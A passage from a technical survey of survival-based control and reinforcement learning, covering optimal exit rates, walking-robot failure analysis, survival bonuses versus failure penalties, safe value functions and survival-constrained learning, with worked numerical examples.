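with equality if the policy always takes a maximizing action. In a finite system, $\Psi$ lies between a smallest value $m > 0$ and a largest value $M$ on the safe states. Every policy therefore has $S(t) \le (L^*)^t\Psi(x)/m$, and the maximizing policy has $S(t) \ge (L^*)^t\Psi(x)/M$. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect the rate. The maximizing policy attains the lowest possible rate while looking only at the current state, and no policy with a clock or a memory can beat it.

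Equations of this kind belong to *risk-sensitive control*, which optimises the growth rate of an average of exponentials instead of an average of sums. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) surveys the subject and notes that minimising or maximising an exit rate reduces to such a problem. To see why, suppose each step has a cost of $-\log(1-h)$, where $h$ is the hazard, and the state keeps evolving after death, as in Yoshida's derivation. If $C$ is the total cost along a path up to time $t$, then $e^{-C}$ is the path's survival probability, and its average over paths is $S(t)$. Maximising the growth rate of this average minimises the failure rate exactly, whereas Yoshida's log reward maximises only a lower bound on survival.

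In Biswas and Borkar's terminology, this controller is *risk-seeking* because it will accept a higher average cost in return for more variation between paths. Accepting the higher cost is correct because the action with the higher average cost can also have the higher chance of survival, as in the earlier choice between two actions.

The fixed-horizon recursion gives a way to compute $\Psi$. When many steps remain, each further step multiplies the best survival probability by nearly the same number, $L^*$, in every state. These probabilities shrink towards zero, but their ratios between states approach those of $\Psi$, so the best action stops depending on the time remaining. This would explain why the best heating commands found by Abate and colleagues were so similar at every step except the last few.

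*Analysis of Controlled Biological Switches via Stochastic Motion Planning* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Milias-Argeitis and Chatterjee, 2013) used this behaviour to design a controller for a simulated genetic switch. The switch consists of two genes that repress each other, so a cell normally settles with a lot of one protein and little of the other. The controller adjusts how fast the cell produces each protein and tries to hold both near the unstable balance between these two states, but molecular noise makes eventual escape certain.

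They knew of no direct numerical method for the eigenvalue equation, so they solved the fixed-horizon equation backwards in time. Its solution quickly settled into a constant shape, which then shrank at the optimal exit rate. From this shape they obtained a policy that does not depend on time and switches each production rate between zero and twice its normal level. The exit rate was lowest when the controller could adjust both genes, higher with one gene and highest with none.

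### Controlled diffusions and the process conditioned never to exit

Arapostathis and Borkar (2020), in *A variational characterization of the optimal exit rate for controlled diffusions*, treat the same criterion for continuous motion. The controller chooses the drift, while the noise acts in every direction and does not depend on the control. In a bounded region with a smooth boundary, the lowest exit rate $\lambda^*$ satisfies

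$$\max_a \mathcal{L}^a\Psi(x) + \lambda^*\,\Psi(x) = 0 \ \text{ inside}, \qquad \Psi > 0 \ \text{ inside}, \qquad \Psi = 0 \ \text{ on the boundary},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^a$ is the generator under action $a$. In the equation for the expected time to failure, the constant 1 stood in place of $\lambda^*\Psi(x)$.

The optimal rate is the same from every starting point. A policy that depends only on the current state attains it if and only if it takes a maximizing action at almost every point. Arapostathis and Borkar attribute this to a 2010 article by Biswas and Borkar, which compared only policies of this kind. They add that, by the same argument, policies that also depend on time or history do no better.

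The Brownian example has an exact solution for unit noise on the interval $(-1,1)$ with a drift of at most 1. Since $\Psi$ falls from the centre towards the boundary, the best policy is full drift towards the centre, as it was for the expected time to failure. On the right half the equation becomes

$$\tfrac12\Psi'' - \Psi' + \lambda^*\Psi = 0, \qquad \Psi'(0) = 0, \qquad \Psi(1) = 0,$$

and its positive solution is $\Psi(x) = (1-x)e^x$ with $\lambda^* = 1/2$. Without control, the solution is $\Psi(x) = \cos(\pi x/2)$ and the rate is $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$. Control therefore cuts the long-run failure rate by about 60%, while it raises the expected time to failure from the centre from 1 to 2.19.

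The starting point still matters. With control, $\Psi(0.9)$ is about a quarter of $\Psi(0)$, so a run that starts at 0.9 is about a quarter as likely to survive a long time as one that starts at the centre. After the first moments, both survival curves fall at the same rate.

Arapostathis and Borkar's main result expresses the exit rate through the *process conditioned never to exit*. This process describes the rare runs that stay inside until a very distant time, which look like the original motion with an extra drift away from the boundary. For one-dimensional motion with unit noise, the extra drift is the slope of $\log\Psi$. It grows without limit near the boundary, so the conditioned process never leaves. The exit rate equals half the average squared extra drift, so a system that would need a strong push to stay inside forever fails quickly without one.

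This explains a coincidence in the problem Lefebvre and Whittle studied, where control effort was penalized. With all constants equal to 1, the drift that keeps the state inside forever is the slope of $\log\cos(\pi x/2)$, and its average penalty of $\pi^2/8$ per unit of time equals the failure rate of the uncontrolled motion.

The stationary distribution of the conditioned process differs from the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes runs that have survived so far. Some of those runs are about to fail, so the quasi-stationary distribution puts more weight near the boundary. Without control, its density is proportional to $\cos(\pi x/2)$, compared with $\cos^2(\pi x/2)$ for the conditioned process.

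Arapostathis and Biswas (2019), in *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, extend the theory of optimal exit rates to systems that also make jumps, which can carry the state from deep inside the safe region straight to failure. They give reliability theory as a source of such problems, since engineers often want to keep a system within a given region for as long as possible.

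### Measuring the rate for walking robots

Byl and Tedrake (2008), in *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain*, applied tools from stochastic processes to two simple walkers, the compass gait walker and a rimless wheel that rolls on its bare spokes. They later used a model with 411,000 states for the compass gait walker. Numerical software can find the largest eigenvalue of such a model quickly, but solving for the expected time from every state takes longer. Benallegue and colleagues needed a measure of this kind because both of their walkers had stable gaits on flat ground. They point out that the walkers therefore balanced equally well there, and only rough ground could show a difference between them.

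To use the eigenvalue, one must first replace the robot's continuous state with a finite list of states, called a *mesh*. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, build the mesh outwards from a single safe state. They record the robot's state whenever its left foot lands. From each state on the list, they simulate one gait cycle (two steps) for every disturbance under consideration. If the robot falls, the transition leads to the failure state. If it lands in a state further than a chosen distance from every listed state, they add the new state to the list. Otherwise, they use the nearest listed state in its place. They stop when no new states appear.

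This gives a table of where each disturbance leads from each state. Weighting the disturbances by their probabilities turns the table into a transition matrix. Talele and Byl can then study a different mixture of the same disturbances by changing the weights, without running new simulations.

Talele and Byl applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot with five links and a mass of 70 kg. They trained two policies by reinforcement learning, rewarding forward speed until the robot fell and slightly penalising torque. One policy trained without disturbances and the other with random pushes of up to 1,000 newtons. They then tested both on flat ground, where 60% of gait cycles included one of four pushes of 1,000 newtons. The expected time to failure was 32 gait cycles for the first policy and 10,467 for the second. When only 20% of cycles included a push, the first policy's expected time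 rose to 117 cycles. They analysed only the highest-scoring policy from each kind of training, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

Training with pushes also shrank the mesh, from 28,757 states under the first policy to 857 under the second at the same spacing. Each state consisted of 13 numbers, but as the spacing was reduced, the number of states grew as if they filled a space of about 4.2 dimensions under the first policy and 3.3 under the second. Halving the spacing would therefore multiply the number of states by about 19 under the first policy and 10 under the second, compared with about 8,000 if the states filled all 13 dimensions. The method is practical only because the policies keep the robot in a small part of its state space.

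In the model, disturbances that were harmless separately could also cause falls when combined. The second policy never fell when all the pushes were forward, at 600 newtons and at two possible moments in the gait cycle, or when they were all backward. When both kinds occurred, it fell after 32,260 cycles on average, although the total probability of a push was the same. The timing of pushes also affected the expected time to failure. If 2% of cycles included a push, chosen at random from 20 types, the expected time was about 4,900 cycles. Leaving out the four types that came in the first tenth of a second raised it to 958,000.

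An infinite expected time in this model means that no sequence of the listed pushes leads to a fall. A slightly different push, or the small differences that the mesh ignores, could still knock the robot over. Talele and Byl report how the size of the mesh changes with its spacing, but not whether the expected times change too.

When failures are rare, $1-L$ must be estimated accurately, because a small error in the eigenvalue $L$ can cause a large error in the expected time, $1/(1-L)$. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) estimates the transition matrix of a simple hopping robot in several ways. About 6.6 million simulated hops gave a largest remaining eigenvalue of 0.9917. A shortcut that chooses a few representative disturbances for each state needed only about 660 simulated hops and gave 0.9877. The eigenvalues differ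 by only 0.4%, and the paper describes the results as deviating slightly. But the expected times are $1/0.0083 = 120$ hops and $1/0.0123 = 81$ hops, so the shortcut underestimates the expected time by about a third.

### Variation between runs and between starting states

The expected time is also a poor guide to how long any single run will last, so Saglam and Byl's *First Passage Value* adds the standard deviation and lower limits on run length that hold with a chosen level of confidence. A run that starts from the quasi-stationary distribution lasts longer than $\log p/\log L$ steps with probability $p$. For $p$ and $L$ close to 1, this limit is roughly $1-p$ times the mean. About 90% of runs last longer than a tenth of the mean, 99% last longer than a hundredth of it, and only about 37% last longer than the mean itself.

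A designer who wants 99% confidence can therefore count on only about 105 gait cycles from the walking policy with a mean of 10,467. Reporting this lower limit next to the mean makes the difference clear. Saglam and Byl apply the same approach to other totals that build up before failure, such as distance travelled or energy used.

These limits assume that the system has settled into its quasi-stationary distribution. To measure how quickly this happens, Saglam and Byl use the second-largest remaining eigenvalue, $L_2$. The influence of the starting state fades over roughly $1/(1-|L_2|)$ steps. Dividing this by the expected time to failure gives their *memory constant*,

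$$\frac{1-L}{1-|L_2|}.$$

For the hopping robot, $L_2$ is 0.8602, so the influence of the starting state fades over about seven hops and the memory constant is 0.06. Er and Ankaralı nevertheless found that the expected time to failure depended strongly on the robot's starting height. For the rimless wheel, the influence of the starting state falls by about half at each step, and the expected time to failure is nearly the same from most starting states.

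Some starting states can be better than others even when the memory constant is tiny. Saglam and Byl describe a traveller who moves at random between eight European cities, preferring larger ones, until reaching Istanbul. In one version they give Paris an imaginary population of one billion, so the traveller spends nearly all the time there. The memory constant is 0.0001, and the expected journey is 10,823 days from the quasi-stationary distribution but only 2,121 days from Kiev. About four times in five, a traveller in Kiev reaches Istanbul within a few days. Otherwise the traveller reaches Berlin, and the journey from there takes 10,652 days on average. The 2,121-day average is therefore quite untypical of journeys from Kiev.

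### Three policies in three different orders

Early failures of this kind are what make the survival criteria disagree. Suppose a robot can choose between three policies. Policy A has a 1% chance of failing at every step. Policy B begins with a risky manoeuvre that fails at once with probability 30%, but its hazard afterwards is only 0.5% per step. Policy C begins with an even riskier manoeuvre, which fails with probability 60%, and its hazard afterwards is 0.45%. If a failed manoeuvre counts as a failure at time 0, the survival curves are

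$$S_A(t) = 0.99^t, \qquad S_B(t) = 0.7\times 0.995^t, \qquad S_C(t) = 0.4\times 0.9955^t.$$

| Policy | Survival to step 10 | Survival to step 100 | Expected time to failure | Long-run failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.904 | 0.366 | 100 steps | 0.01005 |
| B | 0.666 | 0.424 | 140 steps | 0.00501 |
| C | 0.382 | 0.255 | 88.9 steps | 0.00451 |

Policy A is best for a task of 10 steps. Policy B is best for a task of 100 steps and has the longest expected time to failure. Policy C has the lowest long-run failure rate but is the worst of the three by every other measure in the table.

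Policy A has the higher survival probability until $0.99^t = 0.7\times0.995^t$, at about 71 steps, and policy B has the higher one after that. The discounted sums of these probabilities are $1/(1-0.99\gamma)$ for A and $0.7/(1-0.995\gamma)$ for B, which are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.993$. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers A, by 50.3 to 46.8, while one with a discount factor of 0.995 prefers B, by 70.2 to 66.9. A designer who adjusts the discount factor only to make training more stable could unintentionally change which policy the agent prefers.

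The discount factor at which A and B tie corresponds to a mean horizon of 151 steps, about twice the fixed horizon at which they tie. These horizons can differ because a geometric horizon with a mean of 151 steps often ends much earlier and occasionally much later.

Policy C's survival probability exceeds B's only after about 1,114 steps, when B's has fallen to 0.26%. C is not the best choice under any discount factor below 1, or under the expected time to failure. It has the lowest long-run failure rate because that rate doesn't depend on the factor of 0.4 in front of C's survival curve. C would still have the lowest rate if its opening manoeuvre succeeded only once in a million attempts.

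In Arapostathis and Borkar's setting, the noise can carry the system from any part of the safe region to any other. Every action therefore affects the long-run failure rate, unlike C's opening manoeuvre, which happens only once. But the effect is very small in states that the system rarely revisits, and a numerical method may barely detect a bad action there. A designer who uses the long-run rate should therefore also check survival from the states in which the system will start.

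The criteria agree if each policy starts from its own quasi-stationary distribution. The probability of surviving to time $t$ is then $L^t$, so the policy with the largest $L$ has the highest survival probability at every time and the longest expected time to failure. The criteria can also agree without this condition. For the Brownian controller, pushing towards the centre at full strength is best under all of them, because being closer to the centre is always safer.

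### What a high mean does not guarantee

A policy can have a long expected time to failure even if its chance of surviving the first few steps is arbitrarily small. Suppose a policy's opening manoeuvre fails 99% of the time, ending the run at once, and the system otherwise lasts 14,000 steps on average. Its expected time to failure is 140 steps, the same as policy B's. Policy B's expected time to failure is 40% higher than policy A's, but half of the runs have ended by about step 68 under B and step 69 under A.

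A low mean does limit the chance of long survival. Every run that survives past step $t$ lasts at least $t+1$ steps, so $E[T] \ge (t+1)S(t)$, which gives $S(t) \le E[T]/(t+1)$. A policy with a mean of 140 steps has at most a 14% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, whatever the shape of its survival curve.

A lower limit requires information about the other states. Let $V_{\max}$ be the longest expected time to failure from any safe state under the policy. Up to step $t$, a run accumulates at most $t$ steps. If it is still safe then, its expected remaining time is at most $V_{\max}$. Therefore $E[T] \le t + V_{\max}S(t)$, or

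$$S(t) \ge \frac{E[T]-t}{V_{\max}}.$$

For policy B, $V_{\max}$ is 200 steps, the expected time after a successful manoeuvre. The formula gives a survival probability of at least 0.65 at step 10, close to the true value of 0.666. For the policy with the 1% manoeuvre, $V_{\max}$ is 14,000 and the lower bound is only 0.9%. For the coin, the expected time is longest just after a tail, so the chance of getting through the first 100 flips is at least 99%.

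A high mean time to failure is therefore good evidence of early safety only if the expected time from the starting state, $E[T]$, is close to the longest expected time from any state, $V_{\max}$. A system with a nearly constant hazard meets this condition because its expected time to failure hardly depends on its state. For other systems, a designer with a finite model can check the condition by solving the linear equations for the expected time from every state.

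## Ending reward at failure compared with charging a penalty

In most applications an agent also has a task, so its designer has to combine survival with other rewards. One way is to stop all reward at failure and add a *survival bonus*, a constant positive reward, for every step before it. Another is to apply a *failure penalty*, a fixed negative reward, at failure. If failure is absorbing and the discount factor is below 1, the two methods give the same objective up to a constant.

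### Why a bonus equals a penalty

Take a run that fails at step $T$. A bonus of $b$ at each of the steps from 0 to $T-1$ adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b = \frac{b\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every run. The second is the amount that a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at step $T$ subtracts from the total. For a run that never fails, $\gamma^T$ counts as zero and the agent collects the whole first term. The task rewards are the same under both methods, so the two totals differ by the same constant in every run. They therefore rank policies identically and have the same spread.

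At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 at failure, because the discounted value of the future bonuses lost is 100. If the software assigns each reward to the transition that causes it, the penalty arrives one step earlier and the equivalent amount is 99. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a penalty of 100 is equivalent to a bonus of only 0.1, so raising $\gamma$ without changing the penalty weakens it relative to the rewards for each step.

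Without discounting, the two methods differ. Over a fixed horizon of $N$ steps, the bonus adds $b\,E[\min(T,N)]$ to the expected return, while a penalty of $p$ for any failure by step $N$ subtracts $p\,(1-S(N))$. The bonus term therefore depends on the area under the survival curve up to step $N$, and the penalty term depends only on the curve's height at that step. In the earlier comparison, with $N = 100$, policy A does better under the bonus because it lasts 63.4 of the 100 steps on average, against 55.2 for policy B. B does better under the penalty because it survives all 100 steps with probability 0.424, against 0.366 for A. If there is no horizon either, the penalty ranks policies by their probability of ever failing, so it ranks them equally when failure is certain, whereas the bonus still ranks them by expected time to failure.

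### Early failure and idleness

Ending reward at failure deters failure only if the expected total future reward is positive. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 20 steps away, and there is no discounting. Reaching the goal then gives a total reward of −20. An agent that can fail in one step would receive −1 minus any failure penalty, so it will choose to fail unless the penalty exceeds 19. If the goal were 200 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 199.

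A survival bonus cannot solve this problem. If the bonus $b$ is below 1, the net reward for each step is still negative, so failing at once still gives the highest return. If it is above 1, the net reward is positive and the agent never goes to the goal, which is the effect Chatterjee and colleagues warn about when a constant is added to every reward. The equivalence fails here because a run can also end in success, and the bonus stops at the goal too, so it penalises success as heavily as failure. With discounting, a designer can restore the equivalence by adding a reward of $b/(1-\gamma)$ on arrival at the goal.

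The opposite problem is an agent that avoids failure by doing nothing. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it moves, with a 2% chance of failure per step, while standing still is safe and earns nothing. With a bonus of $b$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still forever is worth $100b$. Moving at every step is worth

$$\frac{1+b}{1-0.99\times 0.98} = 33.6\,(1+b).$$

Standing still is better when $b$ exceeds 0.505, which corresponds to a penalty of 50.5. In the penalty version, each step of movement earns 1 and adds an expected penalty of $0.99 \times 0.02 \times p = 0.0198p$, where $p$ is the penalty for failure, and these balance at $p = 50.5$.

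When the penalty is just below the threshold, the robot moves at every step and fails after 50 steps on average, and when it is just above, the robot never moves. No penalty makes it move half the time. The threshold also depends on the hazard, rising to about 1,010 if movement causes failure in only 0.1% of steps. With a penalty of $p$, the agent therefore accepts a chance of failure of up to roughly $1/p$ for each unit of reward. A designer who chooses the penalty by trial and error may not notice that they are setting this limit.

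### Survival maximisers and expected-utility maximisers

Economists face the same trade-off when they model people who can go bankrupt. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, compares an agent that cares only about survival with one that also values what it does before bankruptcy. The agent's wealth follows

$$dY_t = m\,dt + \sqrt{v}\,dB_t,$$

and bankruptcy occurs when $Y$ reaches zero. At each moment the agent chooses the average growth $m$ and the variance $v$ from a fixed set of options, none of which is free of risk. Each option also gives an immediate utility $U(m,v)$.

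The first agent minimises $E[e^{-\delta T}]$, where $T$ is the time of bankruptcy and $\delta$ is the discount rate. This is the probability that bankruptcy comes before a random end time with termination rate $\delta$. Dutta proves that the best policy uses the same option at every level of wealth, namely the one with the largest value of

$$\Lambda(m,v) = \frac{m + \sqrt{m^2 + 2\delta v}}{v}.$$

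From wealth $y$, the probability of bankruptcy before the end time is then $e^{-\Lambda y}$. A constant choice is best because the problem of avoiding the loss of one more unit is the same at every level of wealth, although a richer agent has to lose more units before it is bankrupt. When $\delta$ is small and growth is positive, $\Lambda$ is close to $2m/v$, so the agent picks the choice with the highest ratio of growth to variance.

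The second agent maximises its expected discounted utility up to bankruptcy, so its reward ends at failure, with no penalty and no separate survival bonus. As it gets richer, it moves to options with higher variance, or with both lower growth and a lower ratio of growth to variance, or with all three. Under further assumptions, chiefly that utility is a sum of separate terms for growth and variance, the chosen option's growth never rises with wealth and its variance never falls. If utility also increases with variance and decreases with growth, the agent accepts low utility to stay solvent when it is poor, and takes more utility and more risk when it is rich.

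Dutta applies the model to saving. Growth is average income minus consumption, the variance is fixed, and utility comes from consumption. The survival maximiser consumes as little as possible. The expected-utility maximiser consumes more when it is rich, but its consumption at every level of wealth falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. In the standard model without bankruptcy, consumption approaches average income instead. A very patient agent that can go bankrupt therefore behaves like a survival maximiser, because bankruptcy would end the future consumption that provides nearly all its utility.

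For a fixed discount rate, both agents' bankruptcy probabilities tend to zero as initial wealth grows. The survival maximiser's falls so much faster that the ratio of its probability to the other agent's also tends to zero, unless the option with the highest utility is also the best for survival.

A shortsighted agent that always consumes as much as it can shows how large the gap may become. Suppose the mean and variance of income are both 1, $\delta$ is 0.01, and consumption cannot exceed half of mean income. Starting with a wealth of 1, the shortsighted agent goes bankrupt before the end time with probability 36%, against 13% for the survival maximiser. Starting with a wealth of 5, the probabilities are 0.6% and 0.004%. As starting wealth rises from 1 to 5, the ratio of the two probabilities rises from less than 3 to about 140, but their difference shrinks from 23 percentage points to 0.6.

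A survival bonus doesn't remove this effect. It adds the same amount to the utility of every option, so the best option stays the same and Dutta's result still applies. A large bonus can make the two agents behave similarly at moderate wealth. But at high enough wealth, the expected-utility maximiser takes risks that make it many times more likely to go bankrupt than the survival maximiser, although both probabilities are tiny.

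### When a finite penalty guarantees safety

If some policy can avoid failure altogether, a designer may want a penalty large enough to rule failure out. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough for deterministic systems, under one main assumption.

They start from the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A system outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failure, like a car too close to a wall to stop. The main assumption is that the system fails within some maximum time $T_f$ of leaving the kernel. Smooth continuous models often violate this assumption, because a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail.

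Let $\tau$ be the planning horizon, defined by $\gamma = e^{-1/\tau}$, and let $R$ be the highest reward rate available outside the kernel. In continuous time, an agent that has left the kernel can expect at most

$$R\tau\,(1-e^{-T_f/\tau}) - p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}.$$

The first term is the most it can earn before failing, and the second is the smallest possible discounted penalty. Raising $p$ pushes this total down without limit. Inside the kernel, the best safe controller never pays the penalty, so its value doesn't depend on $p$. Let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest such value anywhere in the kernel. Leaving the kernel never pays once $p$ exceeds

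$$p^* = (R\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T_f/\tau} - R\tau.$$

Above this threshold, every optimal controller for the penalised problem is safe from every state in the kernel. It is also optimal among safe controllers, so the penalty does not distort the task. However, Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems during training.

Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so the required penalty grows exponentially with $T_f/\tau$, the time to failure divided by the planning horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 500 steps after the mistake has to be 152 times as large as an immediate one. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

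In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf. It receives a reward of -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which is 5 time units from the ledge. If it drives over the ledge instead, it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. With a planning horizon of 1, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 time unit, 39 if it lasts 3 and 295 if it lasts 5. For a fall of 1 time unit, lengthening the planning horizon from 0.2 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 59 to 4.2. Lengthening it further raises the threshold again, towards 6, because a longer horizon gives more weight to the negative reward from the whole crossing.

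The threshold also depends on the task reward, and is much lower when the reward distinguishes success from attempts that will end in failure. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that should stay at a fixed distance from a planet, with a discount factor of 0.6. If the satellite earns a reward of 1 only when it is at rest at the right distance, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns the reward near that distance at any speed, it can also collect reward on a path that ends in failure, and the penalty has to be about 111.

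The guarantee depends on a goal of zero risk. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample in which the designer tolerates some. An agent chooses a risky action with probability $\theta$ and a safe one otherwise. The safe action earns nothing, while the risky one earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the numbers treat the choice as made once. The discounted reward is $0.1\theta$ and the discounted risk is also $0.1\theta$, so a risk limit of 0.01 allows $\theta$ up to 0.1, and $\theta = 0.1$ is the best permitted choice. With a penalty $p$, which arrives one step after the reward, the agent maximises

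$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1p).$$

Below $p = 10$, the agent always takes the risky action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every value of $\theta$ gives a total of zero, so all of them are optimal, including certain failure, whose discounted risk is ten times the limit. No penalty makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only optimum. The theory of constrained optimisation guarantees that the right policy is among the optima at $p = 10$, but an algorithm that solves the penalised problem may return any of the others. The moving robot switches abruptly at its threshold for the same reason.

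Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem only for systems without noise. They note that the zero-risk problem has a deterministic optimal controller that does not depend on where runs start, and that neither property holds for constrained problems in general. They expect the result to extend to noisy systems if there is an *invariance kernel*, a set of states from which some controller avoids failure regardless of the noise.

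When there are finitely many states and actions, this can be proved using the pruning procedure described earlier. From every state that the procedure removes, each policy has at least a fixed probability of failing within a fixed number of steps. A large enough penalty therefore makes any action that might lead to such a state worse than staying among the remaining states. The penalty may need to be very large because it has to compensate for both the small probability of failure and its delay.

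The robot that earns 1 by moving is a noisy system of this kind. It is certain to avoid failure only if it stands still, and a penalty above 50.5 makes it stand still. This is correct if the designer accepts no risk of failure, but otherwise the penalty distorts the robot's behavior.

Suppose that standing still also has a 0.1% chance of failure per step, so that the invariance kernel is empty. A penalty above 58.4 again makes the robot stand still, so it earns no reward and fails after 1,000 steps on average. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such systems, and suggest a limit on risk instead.

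### Violations that do not end the process

Some violations do not stop the system at all. A walking robot may briefly exceed the torque limit at its knee and carry on. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the survival approach to violations of this kind. Their method gives each state and action a *continuation probability* $\alpha(s,a)$, which is 1 when there is no violation and lower when there is one. This probability multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor, so the value of an action is

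$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\,\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[Q(s',a')]\big),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action.

The equation describes an agent whose reward can stop even though the system keeps running. After each action, the reward continues with probability $\alpha(s,a)$. Otherwise, the agent loses the reward for that step and all later rewards. If $\alpha$ is always 1, this is ordinary discounting with its constant chance of termination. If $\alpha$ is 0 at every violation, the first violation ends all reward, as an absorbing failure would.

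To see which constraint this represents, let $K$ be the last step before a geometric end time, so that $K = t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Let $B$ be 1 if every coin up to and including step $K$ has come up "continue", and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the agent's discounted total by $1-\gamma$ gives $E[B\,r_K]$, the expected reward at that random step, counted only if the agent is still collecting. Milosevic and colleagues maximise this quantity subject to

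$$P(B=1) \ge \rho,$$

a lower limit on the probability that reward is still flowing at step $K$. The standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight $\eta \ge 0$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Since $P(B=1)$ is the average of $B$,

$$E[B\,r_K] + \eta\,\big(P(B=1)-\rho\big) = E[B\,(r_K+\eta)] - \eta\rho.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so enforcing the constraint with a given weight amounts to adding $\eta$ to every reward, which makes $\eta$ a survival bonus. However, a fixed $\eta$ does not guarantee a particular $\rho$. As with a fixed penalty, a small change in $\eta$ can move the best policy from well below the limit to well above it. To aim at a chosen $\rho$, an algorithm has to adjust $\eta$ during training.

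The calculation also shows why a constant term in the reward matters here. The agent receives it only while its reward continues, so policies with fewer violations collect more of it.

For example, suppose a robot expends 0.2 units of effort per step, whether or not it violates a limit, and each violation sets $\alpha$ to 0.9. If the reward is minus the effort and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's total is $-20$ if it never violates the limit and $-1.65$ if it violates it at every step. The robot gains by violating the limit, because this ends its negative rewards sooner. If the reward is 1 minus the effort, the totals are 80 and 6.6, and the robot gains by respecting the limit. Milosevic and colleagues point out that a reward of this form already contains a survival incentive when $\eta$ is zero.

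Some learning algorithms drop a constant of this kind by design. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method, rewards an agent for keeping its actions partly random, and the usual version leaves out a fixed penalty per decision. Milosevic and colleagues show that this can change the best policy. In their counterexample, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses repeatedly between continuing, which gives a reward of 0.4, and stopping. The best probability of continuing is 71% with the penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per decision and 98% without it, because removing the penalty is equivalent to adding a survival bonus.

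Milosevic and colleagues develop two algorithms that differ in whether this charge applies to decisions made after the imaginary coin has come up "stop". AS-SAC, based on soft actor-critic, treats the decision process as over, so later decisions incur no charge. VT-MPO, based on maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, stops the reward but still applies the charge to later decisions.

The constraint is weaker than a limit on violations at every step. Suppose a policy is certain to avoid a violation for 500 steps and certain to have one at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it still satisfies $P(B=1) \ge 0.99$, because the random step $K$ comes before the violation 99.3% of the time.

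### Multiplying survival probabilities and adding costs

An expected-cost constraint adds up violations, while a continuation probability multiplies their effects. Milosevic and colleagues mostly use

$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)},$$

where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the chance of still collecting reward after a total violation of $G$ is $e^{-\lambda G}$. Both approaches therefore depend on the same total. The expected-cost criterion uses the average of $G$, and the survival criterion uses the average of $e^{-\lambda G}$.

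These averages can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose that all violations occur at the first step and that $\lambda = 0.1$. One policy always has a cost of 10. Another has a 10% chance of a cost of 200 and otherwise no cost.

| Policy | Expected cost | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost of 10 | 10 | $e^{-1} = 0.37$ |
| 10% chance of a cost of 200 | 20 | $0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-20} = 0.90$ |

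The second policy is better than the first under the survival criterion but worse under the expected-cost criterion, so the survival criterion is risk-seeking in the sense introduced earlier.

The two criteria differ because survival probability cannot fall below zero. Once a cost is large enough to make survival very unlikely, increasing it further barely changes the survival probability. If the second policy's cost rose from 200 to 2 million, its survival probability would still be 0.90, but its expected cost would rise to 200,000. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for any survival probability strictly between 0 and 1, the expected cost can be arbitrarily high.

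The appropriate criterion depends on what the cost represents. If it is fuel or radiation exposure, every unit matters, so the designer should add up the total. If a violation means that the robot's gait has broken down, a violation ten times as large may be little worse, so the survival criterion fits better.

A high survival probability does limit how often large costs occur. For any threshold $g$,

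$$P(G \ge g) \le \frac{1 - E[e^{-\lambda G}]}{1-e^{-\lambda g}}.$$

With a survival probability of 0.90 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of a cost of 50 or more is at most about 10%. The bound does not limit how far the cost might exceed 50.

A strict budget for each run poses a different problem because the continuation probability depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the budget is 1 and two histories lead to the same state, one with an accumulated cost of 0 and the other with an accumulated cost of 1. An action that costs 1 is permissible after the first history but not after the second, yet its continuation probability is the same in both cases. Adding the accumulated cost to the state solves this problem, as in the extension that Abate and colleagues suggest for running costs.

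The two criteria agree approximately when $\lambda$ is small, because $e^{-\lambda G}$ is then close to $1 - \lambda G$. In the example, the survival criterion prefers the certain cost of 10 once $\lambda$ is below about 0.0085. However, such a small rate barely reduces the reward after a violation, so the agent may need a large survival bonus before it avoids violations.

They can also agree at larger values of $\lambda$ if the costs have a particular distribution. Milosevic and colleagues describe this distribution with a *violation-depth profile*, which gives, for each level $g$, the expected discounted number of steps at which the total violation so far is at least $g$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the profile is the probability that the total at the random step $K$ is at least $g$. The area under the rescaled profile is the expected discounted cost. The survival probability depends on the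 same profile but weights high levels exponentially less, so one number does not generally determine the other.

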